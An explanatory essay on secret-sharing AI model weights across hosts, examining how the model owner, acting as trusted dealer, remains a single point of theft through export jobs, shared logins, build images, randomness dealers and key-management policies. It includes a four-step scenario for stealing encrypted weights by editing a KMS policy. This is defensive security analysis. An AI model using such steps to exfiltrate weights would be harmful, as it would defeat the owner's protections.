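# The Model Owner as Trusted Dealer of Secret-Shared Model Weights

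## How weights are split into shares and what the dealer sees

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. They contain nearly everything the model gained from training. With enough hardware, anyone who has a complete copy can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The model owner, the organisation that trained the model and decides where it runs, therefore has good reason to keep the weights secret. But the machines that run the model often belong to other organisations, and each of these hosts ordinarily receives all the weights.

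Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique that splits a number into several random-looking pieces, called shares. Enough shares together recover the number, but any smaller set reveals nothing about it. A model owner can split every weight this way and give each of two or three hosts one share of every weight. The hosts can then run the model jointly, although none of them can read it. Cryptographers call the party that splits the weights the dealer. For a finished model, the dealer is normally the owner or software acting for the owner. The dealer starts with the plaintext weights, which are neither split nor encrypted.

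*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced splitting as a way to protect cryptographic keys. A single copy of a key in a well-guarded place is secure, but one accident can destroy it. Copies in several places survive accidents, but each is one more that an intruder, a traitor or a careless employee could expose. Model weights are exposed in the same way when three hosts each hold a full copy, because a thief can pick the host with the worst security. If each host holds only a share, a thief who robs one host gets only random numbers.

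### Additive shares

The simplest method needs only addition. Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so to share a weight of 0.37, the dealer first multiplies it by 100 to get 37. All further arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 137 becomes 37 and −45 becomes 55.

To split the weight 37, the dealer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and sends it to Host A. The dealer then subtracts 82 from 37 and sends Host B the result, −45, which is 55 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 137, which is 37 modulo 100.

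Host A's share contains no information about the weight, since the dealer drew it without looking at the weight. Host B's share depends on the weight but also reveals nothing alone, because each of the hundred possible weights is consistent with it for exactly one first share, and all hundred first shares were equally likely. For example, if the weight had been 10, a first share of 55 would have left Host B with the same 55. This secrecy holds only if the dealer draws a fresh random number for every weight. If the dealer used 82 twice, Host B could subtract its two shares and learn the difference between the two weights. For three hosts, the dealer draws two random numbers and computes the third share from them and the weight.

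*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to finished models. Each owner splits its model's parameters additively and distributes the shares to the computing servers before any query arrives. The software is built on CrypTen, a framework from Facebook AI Research that creates the shares slightly differently. As *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the parties first generate random numbers that sum to zero, for instance 45 and 55 modulo 100. The party that holds the value x, here 37, then adds it to its own number (45 + 37 = 82) "and discards x". The dealer still knows the weight but doesn't need to know the other party's share.

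### Running the model on shares

Multi-party computation (MPC) is the family of methods that lets the hosts compute directly on the shares, without reassembling the model. If they had to reassemble it for every query, storing it in pieces would be of limited use.

Suppose the model multiplies the weight 37 by an input of 3 that both hosts may see. Host A computes 3 × 82 = 246 and keeps 46. Host B computes 3 × 55 = 165 and keeps 65. Without exchanging messages, the hosts now hold shares that add to 111, which is 11 modulo 100. The correct product, 3 × 37 = 111, is also 11 modulo 100. Real systems use a much larger modulus so that results like 111 aren't reduced to a smaller number. CrypTen works with 64-bit integers, which leave room for larger results.

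Only the first layer of the network multiplies the weights by a public input. That layer's output is in shares, so the next layer has to multiply one shared number by another. Neither host can do this alone, because the product depends on both hosts' shares. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a, b and c, with c equal to a times b. The hosts receive the triple already in shares, often from a randomness dealer, a separate helper that never needs to see the weights. The table shows one such multiplication, with the 3 now in shares as well.

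| Quantity | Host A | Host B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 82 | 55 | 37 |
| Input | 41 | 62 | 3 |
| a | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| b | 90 | 38 | 28 |
| c | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Weight − a, which both hosts reveal | 32 | 90 | 22 |
| Input − b, which both hosts reveal | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Product | 87 | 24 | 11 |

The hosts learn 22 and 75. Since neither knows a or b, they learn nothing about the weight or the input from these differences. To get its share of the product, each host adds 75 times its share of a, 22 times its share of b, and its share of c. Host A alone also adds 22 × 75. The two hosts' shares again sum to 11.

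A neural network consists largely of such multiplications and additions, so in principle this is most of what the hosts need. Other steps are harder. A common step in image networks replaces negative numbers with zero, but one share doesn't reveal whether the underlying number is negative. The hosts have to convert their shares into shares of individual bits and work out the sign together, over many rounds of messages. Seo and colleagues rate this step as a worse bottleneck than matrix multiplication, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, as worse still. They timed an image network of about a million weights on a laptop, with every party on the same machine and so no network delay. Ordinary inference took half a millisecond, while two parties computing on shares took 466 milliseconds and three took 1,232. Later systems such as *FuseFSS* (2026) aim to reduce this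 overhead for transformers, the architecture behind language models, when two servers share the work.

### Thresholds

Additive sharing requires every host's shares to rebuild the weights. If Host B loses its disks, Host A's shares are useless, and the owner has to deal new shares from a copy kept elsewhere. Shamir's scheme uses polynomials to avoid this. The dealer can set the threshold, the number of shares needed to rebuild the secret, below the number of hosts.

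For a threshold of two, the polynomial is a straight line. The dealer puts the secret where the line crosses the vertical axis and picks the slope at random. With the weight 37, a random slope of 20 and arithmetic modulo 101 (the scheme needs a prime number), the line is

f(x) = 37 + 20x.

Host 1 receives f(1) = 57, Host 2 receives f(2) = 77 and Host 3 receives f(3) = 97. Any two points determine the line. Hosts 1 and 2 can calculate its slope, 77 − 57 = 20, and subtract that from 57 to get f(0) = 37. Hosts 1 and 3 have points two steps apart that differ by 40, which gives the same slope and the same f(0). The remaining two hosts can therefore still recover the model if one is offline or permanently lost.

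A single point does not narrow down the weight. Host 1 knows that the line passes through 57 at x = 1, but each of the 101 possible weights has exactly one slope that puts the line through that point. For example, a weight of 37 requires a slope of 20, and a weight of 90 requires a slope of 68 (90 + 68 = 158, which is 57 modulo 101). The dealer was equally likely to have drawn any of the 101 slopes. For a higher threshold k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients, and the same counting argument applies to anyone holding k − 1 points.

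Shamir also noticed that the dealer can replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term. A thief cannot combine shares stolen before the change with shares stolen after it. With additive shares, the dealer adds a random number to one share and subtracts it from the other, so 82 and 55 might become 92 and 45. A thief who adds the old 82 to the new 45 gets 27 modulo 100, instead of the correct 37. An attacker who breaks into one host this year and another next year may therefore learn nothing about the secret, provided the dealer refreshed the shares in between and the hosts deleted their old ones.

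### What the guarantee covers

The exact statement is short. Chandramouli, Choudhury and Patra (2021), in *A Survey on Perfectly-Secure Verifiable Secret-Sharing*, define privacy this way: take any group of hosts too small to rebuild the secret, and any two possible secrets. The shares which that group would receive have the same probability distribution in both cases. Nothing in the definition limits the attacker's computing power. A host with one share of a two-share weight could own every computer on earth and would still be guessing. (Implementations that replace true randomness with a pseudorandom generator, as CrypTen does, fall back on the assumption that nobody can predict the generator.)

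Secrecy this strong requires each share to be at least as large as the secret, because a group one share short can't rule out any value of the secret, so the missing share must have at least as many possible values as the secret. Every host therefore stores at least as much data as the whole model, and in practice more. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, while 64-bit shares of it take up 800 gigabytes at every host. If the weights only had to be stored, the owner could encrypt them and split only the short key, which is the use Shamir had in mind. But somebody would then have to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights before running the model, which would put the plaintext back on a machine.

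The definition covers only groups of hosts below the threshold and gives no protection if a larger group pools its shares. With additive shares at two hosts, recovering the weights takes both. With the three-point line, any two of the three hosts are enough, so the tolerance for a lost host also makes theft easier. The non-collusion assumption is that hosts holding enough shares will neither pool them nor all be compromised by the same attacker. This is a claim about companies, contracts, staff and shared software, and no theorem supports it. The secrecy of the weights depends mostly on this assumption, because the mathematics below the threshold is not in doubt.

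Seo and colleagues strengthen the assumption that the servers won't all collude by having each model owner run one of them. Under additive sharing, all the servers must collude to expose a model, so nobody can expose an owner's model without that owner's server. This is a sensible defense against dishonest hosts, but it depends entirely on the owner's server not being compromised.

### The dealer's view

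Unlike the hosts, the dealer sees the weight and every share, whatever the threshold. It knew the weight, 37, before any share existed, then drew 82, computed 55 and sent both out. In Shamir's scheme, it chose the slope and calculated all three points. Raising the threshold from two hosts to twenty would make theft harder for a thief among the hosts, but not for one who can read the dealer's memory.

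Cryptographers call a dealer "trusted" when a scheme assumes that the dealer will not leak the secret. The RFC Editor's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a 2024 specification for splitting a key that signs digital messages, requires the dealer to generate good randomness, delete the secret values after handing out the shares, and keep them confidential. Hosts cannot check the deletion by examining their shares, because 82 and 55 are the same whether or not a copy of 37 survives. Blockchain Commons' *Creating FROST Secret Shares with DKG Using CLI*, a tutorial on the same protocol, recommends distributed key generation instead, in which several servers create shares of a new key that never exists in one place.

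The dealer must generate good randomness, a duty that usually gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose the dealer never leaks a weight, but an attacker has tampered with its random number generator and can predict that Host A's share will be 82. The attacker then needs only Host B's share, 55, to recover the weight, 37. The dealer's faulty generator has reduced the number of shares the attacker must obtain from two to one, even if both hosts behave correctly.

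Verifiable secret sharing protects the hosts from a dishonest dealer who hands out bad shares. In the example above, such a dealer could send Host 3 90 instead of 97. Hosts 1 and 2 would still rebuild 37, but Hosts 1 and 3 would get 91, and Hosts 2 and 3 would get 51. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the shared value in such cases as "not well defined".

Paul Feldman's well-known fix is for the dealer to publish a disguised version of each coefficient. Block (2026) describes the steps in *Verifiable Secret Sharing*, a set of university lecture slides. Everyone agrees on a number g in a setting where computing g to the power of a secret is easy but recovering the secret from the result is infeasible. For the line 37 + 20x, the dealer publishes the values of g^37 and g^20 without revealing the exponents. Host 2, holding 77, checks that g^77 equals g^37 times the square of g^20,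 which it does because 37 + 2 × 20 = 77. A host that received a point off the line would find a mismatch and report it.

Feldman's method suits signing keys better than weights. A signing key is a huge random number, so publishing g to that power is safe. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, and anyone could try them all until one matched. A version for weights would have to mix extra randomness into what the dealer publishes, or pack many weights into each secret. Chandramouli and colleagues report that verifiable sharing with perfect security requires more than three times as many parties as there are corrupt ones, so tolerating one corrupt host takes at least four hosts. Smaller groups need schemes with less than perfect security. Some of these accept a negligible chance of error. Others rely on a computational assumption, including Chen and Lindell's scheme for groups without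 an honest majority, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*. With two hosts and plain additive shares, a consistency check can detect little, since any two numbers add up to some weight.

Even when verification works, its guarantees depend on whether the dealer is honest. Under Chandramouli and colleagues' definition, privacy holds if the dealer is honest. If the dealer is corrupt, the definition guarantees only commitment, meaning that the honest hosts will all rebuild the same value, which need not be the one the dealer was supposed to share. Block describes the outcome as the honest parties being able to reconstruct "some secret". Verification can thus stop a rogue dealer from leaving the hosts with inconsistent shares, but it does not establish that they hold the right model. It also cannot stop the dealer from leaking the weights, because a dealer can hand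 out valid shares and still give the original to someone else.

An attacker who breaks into Host B gets only the share 55, which could belong to any weight. An attacker who breaks into the dealer's systems gets the weight itself, 37, and doesn't need the shares. For a split model, the dealer is the model owner, along with every employee, deployment tool and key store through which someone can act in the owner's name. Secret sharing doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who gains access through any of these.

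## The case that the owner's staff and systems connect every host

An attacker who wants the weights of a split model will start with the owner if it is easier to rob than the hosts. Attacking the owner may also be the easiest way to get the shares. An owner that sets up the hosts itself also administers them, so anyone who steals its credentials can collect a share from each. On this argument, splitting the weights is pointless because it adds a great deal of computation without making the easiest theft any harder.

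### Who can rebuild the weights

Designers of two-server systems usually consider only the servers when deciding who might collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on evaluating decision trees across two servers, states the non-collusion assumption this way. On that view, the only group that can rebuild the weights is Host A and Host B together.

With the owner included, the three parties can form seven different groups, and five of them can rebuild the weights. Only Host A alone and Host B alone cannot. After removing every group that contains a member it doesn't need, the true list is:

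- Host A and Host B together
- the owner alone

Security papers assume that the model owner is safe. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition scheme that runs on two cloud servers, treats the organization as "fully trusted" and names the two servers as the only adversaries. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) describes Otak, a system in which a model owner uploads shares of a neural network to two clouds. Its security definitions cover an attacker who corrupts the machines at one of the two clouds. These definitions are reasonable, because the owner already knows its own model, but they leave out an attacker who acts with the owner's access and so knows the model too.

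*Pura* also gives a reason to think the servers won't collude. They belong to competing cloud companies, and collusion would leave evidence in a competitor's hands. This is a fair point about the companies' motives, but an attacker who holds an administrator's password for both servers doesn't need either company's cooperation.

Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, illustrate this objection with an app that backs up its users' secret keys. The developer splits each key across virtual machines at different cloud companies. Because the developer still administers every machine, the developer remains "a central point of attack", and a thief with the developer's credentials can recover every user's key. Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flock*, also conclude that a provider that deploys the machines on each cloud controls them all, "reducing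 the system to a single trust domain". The cryptocurrency bridge Multichain had this weakness because its key-share servers all ran under its chief executive's cloud account.

Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, add that if everyone already trusts one administrator, that administrator could run the whole application without multi-party computation. A model owner who did this would avoid the slowdown from multi-party computation, which Seo and colleagues measured at nearly a thousandfold for a small image network.

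These researchers mostly consider data that belongs to users or to several organizations, which no single administrator should see. A model owner is entitled to see its own weights, so dishonest administrators are less of a concern here, but stolen credentials are just as much of a concern.

### One release, from checkpoint to running shares

Suppose an owner has trained a model and its own engineers will run it as shares at Hosts A and B. They use a provisioning pipeline, a set of automated systems that prepares the model and its software and installs them on the hosts. Companies differ in the details, but most of the steps are hard to avoid.

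Training leaves a checkpoint, a file with the finished weights, in the owner's storage, often alongside earlier ones. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design paper, notes that the weights are unencrypted at this stage unless the final training steps ran inside sealed hardware. An export job reads the checkpoint and converts the weights to whole numbers. Storage administrators and anyone who can use the job's account can copy the checkpoint. An engineer or automated coding agent with permission to edit the export script could add one line that writes a second copy elsewhere.

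The splitting job then has the weight, 37, and both shares, 82 and 55, in memory at the same time. An administrator who can take a snapshot of that machine can get all three numbers, and so can anyone who finds a temporary file or crash report the job left behind.

If one job uploads both shares through one storage folder, anyone who can read the folder can add them together to recover the weights. The splitting job can prevent this by encrypting each share so that only the intended host can decrypt it, but this doesn't protect the weights during export and splitting.

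Engineers also need to log in to the hosts to install and repair software. If the same account opens both hosts, an attacker who gets into it can copy 82 from one and 55 from the other. Putting the hosts with different cloud companies doesn't help when one sign-on works at both. Owners also have a strong temptation to use only one cloud, because the hosts exchange many messages and distance slows them down. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) timed a simple classifier on a dataset of flower measurements. With MASCOT, an established protocol, inference took 2.6 milliseconds when all the machines were together and 361 milliseconds when they were in three different regions. Their own protocol, which handles many inputs in a batch, slowed down much less. The three regions stood in for three cloud companies, but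 all belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS). That is reasonable in a speed test, but in production it would put every share within reach of one cloud company and possibly one customer account.

An attacker may be able to steal the shares without logging in, by tampering with the hosts' software image, a packaged copy of the operating system and programs. If the owner builds one image for both hosts, a single malicious change can make both send out their shares. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this kind of attack. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building secure enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone with network access could have inserted malware.

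Every software update reopens the same route. *Dstack* (2025) presents a framework for applications in trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. It reports that existing TEE platforms lack robust ways to stop developers from replacing a harmless application with a malicious version. The owner could give up its access after installation, but Dauterman and colleagues found that cryptocurrency custody companies that lock themselves out of their own machines can no longer fix bugs.

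Monitoring programs often run on each host with high privileges, but an owner can leave them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest also leaving out control programs that would give a cloud company's operators access to its customers' virtual machines. Administrators would still have the control plane, the interfaces for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring machines. They could duplicate Host A's virtual machine without logging in to Host A, and the duplicate would contain Host A's share, 82.

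Finally, the owner needs a backup in case one of the two hosts loses its share. RAND, a research organization, includes regular backups of the weights in its security controls for deployed models, along with a central inventory of production models and regular patching. These measures are sensible, but each requires an owner-side system that holds the weights, records where they are or can change the software around them. RAND also recommends role-based access and separation between systems, which would reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights through these systems, but not to zero, because somebody has to be able to restore the backup.

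### The key-management route

The owner can encrypt its stored copies, but it must then control who can decrypt them. Companies usually do this with a key-management system (KMS), a service that stores encryption keys and restricts who may use them.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary cloud storage, and only a trusted execution environment (TEE) may decrypt them. The TEE sends the key management service (KMS) an attestation, which is a signed hardware report of the code running inside it. The KMS checks the report against a policy, then returns the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it. A thief who copies the stored weights can't use them without the key, which a good KMS does not leak.

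The paper then describes how an attacker could get around all of this after taking over the owner's administrator account at AWS:

1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket.
2. The attacker looks up which KMS key encrypted them.
3. The attacker edits the policy on that key, adding permission for themselves to decrypt.
4. The attacker uses the KMS to decrypt the weights.

The paper explains that a KMS replaces "knowing the key" with "having authorization in the KMS API policy" as the condition for decrypting. Anyone allowed to edit the policy can therefore decrypt the model, even if the policy is flawless, without breaking a cipher, stealing a key or touching the TEE. The paper lists several ways an attacker might get such a person's access, including social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token and a recruited insider.

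This scenario is a design exercise, not a recorded theft, and it doesn't involve split weights, but it easily applies to them. If the owner keeps an encrypted backup of the whole model in that account, an attacker can get the weight, 37, with one policy edit and ignore the hosts. If the account manages the keys for both hosts' stored shares, the attacker can get the shares, 82 and 55, with two edits.

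The owner could run a KMS on its own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this removes the risk that an attacker edits the policy in the cloud, but the owner then has to secure the machine and its network connection, and write the code that checks attestation reports. The owner could also keep the keys inside a TEE. Their paper also recommends logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline except while the model loads. Keeping it offline shortens the time an attacker has to act. Logging helps less, because the weights may already have been stolen by the time the owner reads the log.

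### The randomness dealer

Some owners would also have a part in every query. Hosts use up Beaver triples when they multiply secret-shared numbers, and the owner may supply those triples.

In the earlier multiplication, the weight x was 37 and the random number a was 15, and both hosts saw the difference, 22. The randomness dealer knows that a is 15, because it chose the number, but it doesn't see the 22 that passes between the hosts. Anyone who has both numbers can add them:

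(x − a) + a = 22 + 15 = 37.

An attacker who controls the randomness dealer therefore needs only one of the two hosts. This adds two groups to the list of those that can rebuild the weights: the randomness dealer with Host A, and the randomness dealer with Host B.

Otak's hosts mask the weights once, when they load the model. If Y is a layer's weight matrix and B is a random matrix of the same size, both hosts compute F = Y − B and use it for every later query. An attacker who knows B therefore needs to copy F only once, from either host, to recover Y. But Otak has no ordinary dealer who would know B. TEEs generate it in the first version of the design, and in the later version the hosts generate it jointly, each choosing its own random share. *Chameleon* (2018) does have a third party, which generates the triples from two random seeds and gives one seed to each host. The seeds reduce traffic,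 but an attacker inside one host then needs only the other host's seed to reconstruct the value a.

Masks also appear in the nonlinear steps of systems such as *FuseFSS*. A dealer picks a random mask r, and the hosts reveal x + r. Anyone who knows r and sees this sum can recover x. Although x is an intermediate result and not a weight, someone who knows a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights with linear algebra, given enough different queries. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) state that the sharing method in their design adds "no formal confidentiality" over having their protected hardware module compute the step directly, because the module both generates r and checks x + r.

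Systems differ in who supplies the randomness. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) describes some in which a trusted third party does and one in which the user does. *ARIANN* (2020) assumes that nobody colludes with the dealer, and expects the dealer to be an institution concerned about its reputation. It suggests that the hosts check the dealer's material by opening a random sample, which would expose faulty numbers but not a dealer who keeps a copy of correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' protocol, the client holds the model, splits it and also generates the triples, so one party deals both the weights and the randomness.

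An owner that also acts as the randomness dealer learns nothing new, but it creates another target that has to stay online. The splitting job runs once per release, whereas the dealer has to supply fresh material for as long as the model answers queries. Xue and colleagues cite 17.1 gigabytes of this material for a single query to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and 256 gigabytes for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2-7B. Most of it is keys for the nonlinear steps. Even if the owner had destroyed every plaintext copy of its weights, it would still be running a service that could expose them with the help of one host.

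The hosts can avoid the problem by making the triples themselves. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, names two methods, oblivious transfer and homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) uses it in a way that can reproduce the triple from the earlier example. Host A picks 50 and 90 as its shares of a and b, and Host B picks 65 and 38. Each can multiply its own two numbers, but c also needs 50 × 38 and 65 × 90, which mix the two hosts' numbers. The steps, modulo 100, are:

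1. Host A encrypts 50 and 90 and sends them to Host B.
2. Host B computes 50 × 38 + 90 × 65 under encryption, adds a random number, say 57, and sends back the result.
3. Host A decrypts it and gets 7. It adds its own product, 50 × 90, which is 0 modulo 100, so its share of c is 7.
4. Host B takes its own product, 65 × 38, which is 70, and subtracts 57. Its share of c is 13.

The shares add up to 20, which is 15 × 28 modulo 100, and no outsider ever knew a or b. The drawback is traffic, which Nawaz and colleagues put at over 1,000 times the input size for a small layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. Their own method reduces this to 16 times. For the nonlinear steps, Xue and colleagues report that making the keys without a dealer has so far taken far more resources than using them.

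### Separately run pipelines

The owner doesn't have to set up both hosts, though much of the case against splitting assumes that it does. Dauterman and colleagues describe giving control to different organizations that run their servers on different clouds and different hardware. The owner would send each host one share and nothing else, and would have no account at either. Each host would build its own software, monitor its own machines, and encrypt its share with keys that only it controls.

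| What the attacker controls | How the attacker gets the weight | With separate pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts A and B | Adds 82 and 55 | Still open |
| A login that works on both hosts | Copies 82 and 55 | Closed |
| The build system for a shared image | Makes both hosts send out their shares | Closed, unless both accept the same malicious source code |
| The KMS policy for both hosts' keys | Decrypts 82 and 55 | Closed |
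| The randomness dealer and one host | Adds 15 to 22 | Closed if the hosts make their own triples |
| The owner's backup, or the KMS policy for its key | Reads 37 | Still open |
| The export or splitting job | Reads 37 | Still open |

The exception for source code is serious. Two hosts that compile the same program on separate machines are safe from a compromised build server, and reproducible builds let them check that their results match. Neither precaution helps if the program itself contains a backdoor or an exploitable bug. Dauterman and colleagues exclude such flaws from their framework and say that protecting against them would require different implementations or formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the code does what it should.

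Separate organizations can administer the hosts, but this is slow to arrange. Mozilla runs one of the two servers that add up Firefox usage statistics, and the nonprofit ISRG runs the other. ISRG had to debug software across organizations with no common release process, and Meta needed months to bring a new advertiser into a joint computation. Kaviani and colleagues report that many cryptocurrency wallets share keys only between the provider and the customer because other suitable organizations are so hard to find. Hosting shares of a large language model would take far more hardware than adding up browser statistics, so even fewer organizations would be suitable.

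Flock, the approach Kaviani and colleagues propose, doesn't suit model weights. In Flock, each user's software sets up machines at several clouds, so the app's provider never controls them all. This works because the user owns the secret. With model weights, the model owner owns the secret, so Flock would put the model owner back in charge of the machines. Flock also doesn't protect a user whose device an attacker compromises during an active session.

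If the owner administers both hosts, it is hard to rebut the argument that splitting the model is pointless against owner-side attackers. Separate pipelines weaken that argument considerably, because stolen owner credentials no longer give access to the shares. The owner still has to export and split the model, because a host that did either job would see all of it. The owner can limit who works on these jobs and delete the files afterwards, but must repeat both jobs for each new version of the model.

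## The case that splitting protects against hosts and was never meant to bind the owner

A defender of splitting can accept that the owner has to hold the whole model, and that the owner's staff, backups and export job could all leak it, but argue that splitting was only meant to protect the weights from the hosts. On this view, objecting that the owner can still leak the weights is like objecting that a safe-deposit box doesn't stop its renter from giving the contents away.

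### A party may know its own input

The defense starts from the definition of security in multi-party computation. Jarin (2021), in *PRICURE*, gives the usual setup. Several parties each hold a private input, x₁ to xₘ, and together they compute

y = f(x₁, …, xₘ).

The result must be correct, and no party may learn anything beyond it. Each party also knows its own input, which the definition allows.

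Suppose two colleagues want to know who earns more without revealing their salaries. One earns 37 thousand and the other 52 thousand. With a secure protocol, they both learn that the second earns more, and nothing else. The first colleague still knows her own salary and can tell anyone she likes, and the protocol hasn't failed if she does.

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, build the same rule into a formal proof. Their protocol divides a model between a trusted party, Charlie, and an untrusted one, David. To show that David learns nothing he shouldn't, they construct a simulator, an algorithm that is given only the query, the model's answer and David's own part of the model, and forges a record of everything David sees during the query. If nobody can tell the forgery from the real record, David could have written the record himself, so he learned nothing more from Charlie's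 messages. Because the simulator is given David's part, his knowledge of that part never counts as a leak.

An owner who splits a weight of 37 into 82 and 55 passes this test trivially. The weight is the owner's input, and the owner also draws the random number, so a simulator that starts with both can reproduce everything the owner sees. The owner would still pass if it published the weight the next day. The defenders are therefore right that an owner who knows its own weights breaks no guarantee. But for the same reason, such a proof can't reassure anyone worried about the owner.

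### Who splits, and whom the proofs cover

The published designs follow this pattern. A group at Microsoft designed *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), the system that Jain and colleagues analyze, to move most of a language model's computation from expensive, secure cloud servers to cheaper machines that a thief might control. The owner splits the important weight matrices, keeps the most valuable part of each on a trusted server (Charlie) and sends the rest to the cheaper machine (David).

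The split uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Charlie keeps a few of the largest patterns. David gets everything else in the clear, including whole layers that the owner considers less important. David's part consists of real weights with the most useful piece missing, so unlike a share in Shamir's scheme, it doesn't look random.

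A single weight is enough to show the protocol. Say the weight is 37, and Charlie keeps 30 of it while David gets 7. The input to this layer is 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 127.

1. Before the query, Charlie draws a random number, 80, and computes 7 × 80 = 560, which is 52.
2. Charlie hides the input by adding the random number, and sends David 3 + 80 = 83.
3. David computes 7 × 83 = 581, which is 73, and sends it back.
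4. Charlie subtracts 52 to get 21, which is 7 × 3, and adds 30 × 3 = 90. The total is 111, the correct value of 37 × 3.

David sees only 83, which could hide any input. Without the mask, he could collect each layer's inputs and outputs and solve for Charlie's part.

The first step matters most for the question of the owner, because Charlie can't compute 52 without knowing David's 7. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that Charlie has "to hold onto the original decomposed critical matrices". Since every query needs a fresh random number, the trusted server has to keep both 30 and 7, and therefore 37, for as long as it prepares new masks. (It also has to do a multiplication as large as David's for each query, so for these layers SLIP reduces the work done while the user waits but not the total work.) An attacker who takes over the trusted server gets the complete weights of the most valuable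 layers.

SLIP's threat model rules this out by assumption. The attacker has unlimited physical access to David's machine and full administrator rights on it, but Charlie is "a completely trusted entity" that the attacker can reach only by sending ordinary queries. Jain and colleagues also cover a David who returns false results. Charlie tests each answer against k secret random vectors, and in a network with L layers the chance of accepting a wrong output is at most L/pᵏ, where p is the modulus. They give no matching test for a dishonest Charlie, and their setting doesn't require one.

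Even against David, the proof has a gap that additive sharing doesn't. The proof shows that the messages are harmless but assumes that David's part of the model is too. Jain and colleagues call a split "safe" if anyone who can approximate the model using David's part could do about as well just by querying the model from outside. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has such a split.

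They have some evidence for it. In three small models, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain kinds of layer in a single block raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 into the thousands. When they tried to repair the exposed part of one model, Phi-2, by training it further on a public dataset, they recovered only some of its performance. But that attack used fairly little data and computing power, and the definition covers every efficient attacker, including one with far more of both.

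Jarin's PRICURE is closer to ordinary secret sharing. In its example, several hospitals have each trained a model on their own patients and want to offer a combined diagnosis without showing each other their models. Each hospital splits its weights additively and sends the shares to servers whose operators promise not to collude. The client splits the medical image the same way. A separate aggregator combines the models' answers and adds random noise, which makes it harder for the client to work out whose records were in the training data. In a test on handwritten digits with up to 50 model owners, splitting took an average of 48 milliseconds per model and producing the answer took about 1.5 seconds per model.

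PRICURE's threat model does include the hospitals, but as threats to one another. The protocol is meant to stop Hospital 1 from learning Hospital 2's weights, not to keep Hospital 1 from its own.

| Design | Who splits the weights | Who must not learn them | Whom the design trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | The owner's side | The untrusted machine | The owner's server, completely |
| PRICURE | Each model owner | The servers, the client and the other owners | The servers not to collude, and the aggregator not to leak results |
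| Otak | The owner | An attacker at one of two clouds | The owner, and at least one cloud |

All of these designs explicitly assume a trusted owner, so none is meant to protect a model from the company that trained it.

### Every host is another place to steal the model

The practical reason for an owner to split model weights is the one Shamir gave for splitting keys: every complete copy is another that a thief could reach.

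Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in 2025 that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the compute providers that host them. Anthropic's security policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. But its Claude models were available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which suggested that the weights were in many of those companies' data centers. All three companies build their own AI models and might want a competitor's. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to the machines, alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team with enough time at the hardware could extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

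He didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The argument depends on the fact that whoever controls a machine has a better chance than an outsider of reading what is on it, not on these guesses.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He wouldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams that steal from their own customers with executives' approval.

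A technical reply is that Amazon says its Nitro servers give no employee, however senior, any way to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating hardware protections. He also took Anthropic's design paper with Pattern Labs, which describes how a data center could resist such attacks, as a sign that current ones don't. That inference is reasonable, but a company can also recommend measures that some of its suppliers already have in place. Outsiders can't settle the question because neither Anthropic nor its providers publish enough about the machines.

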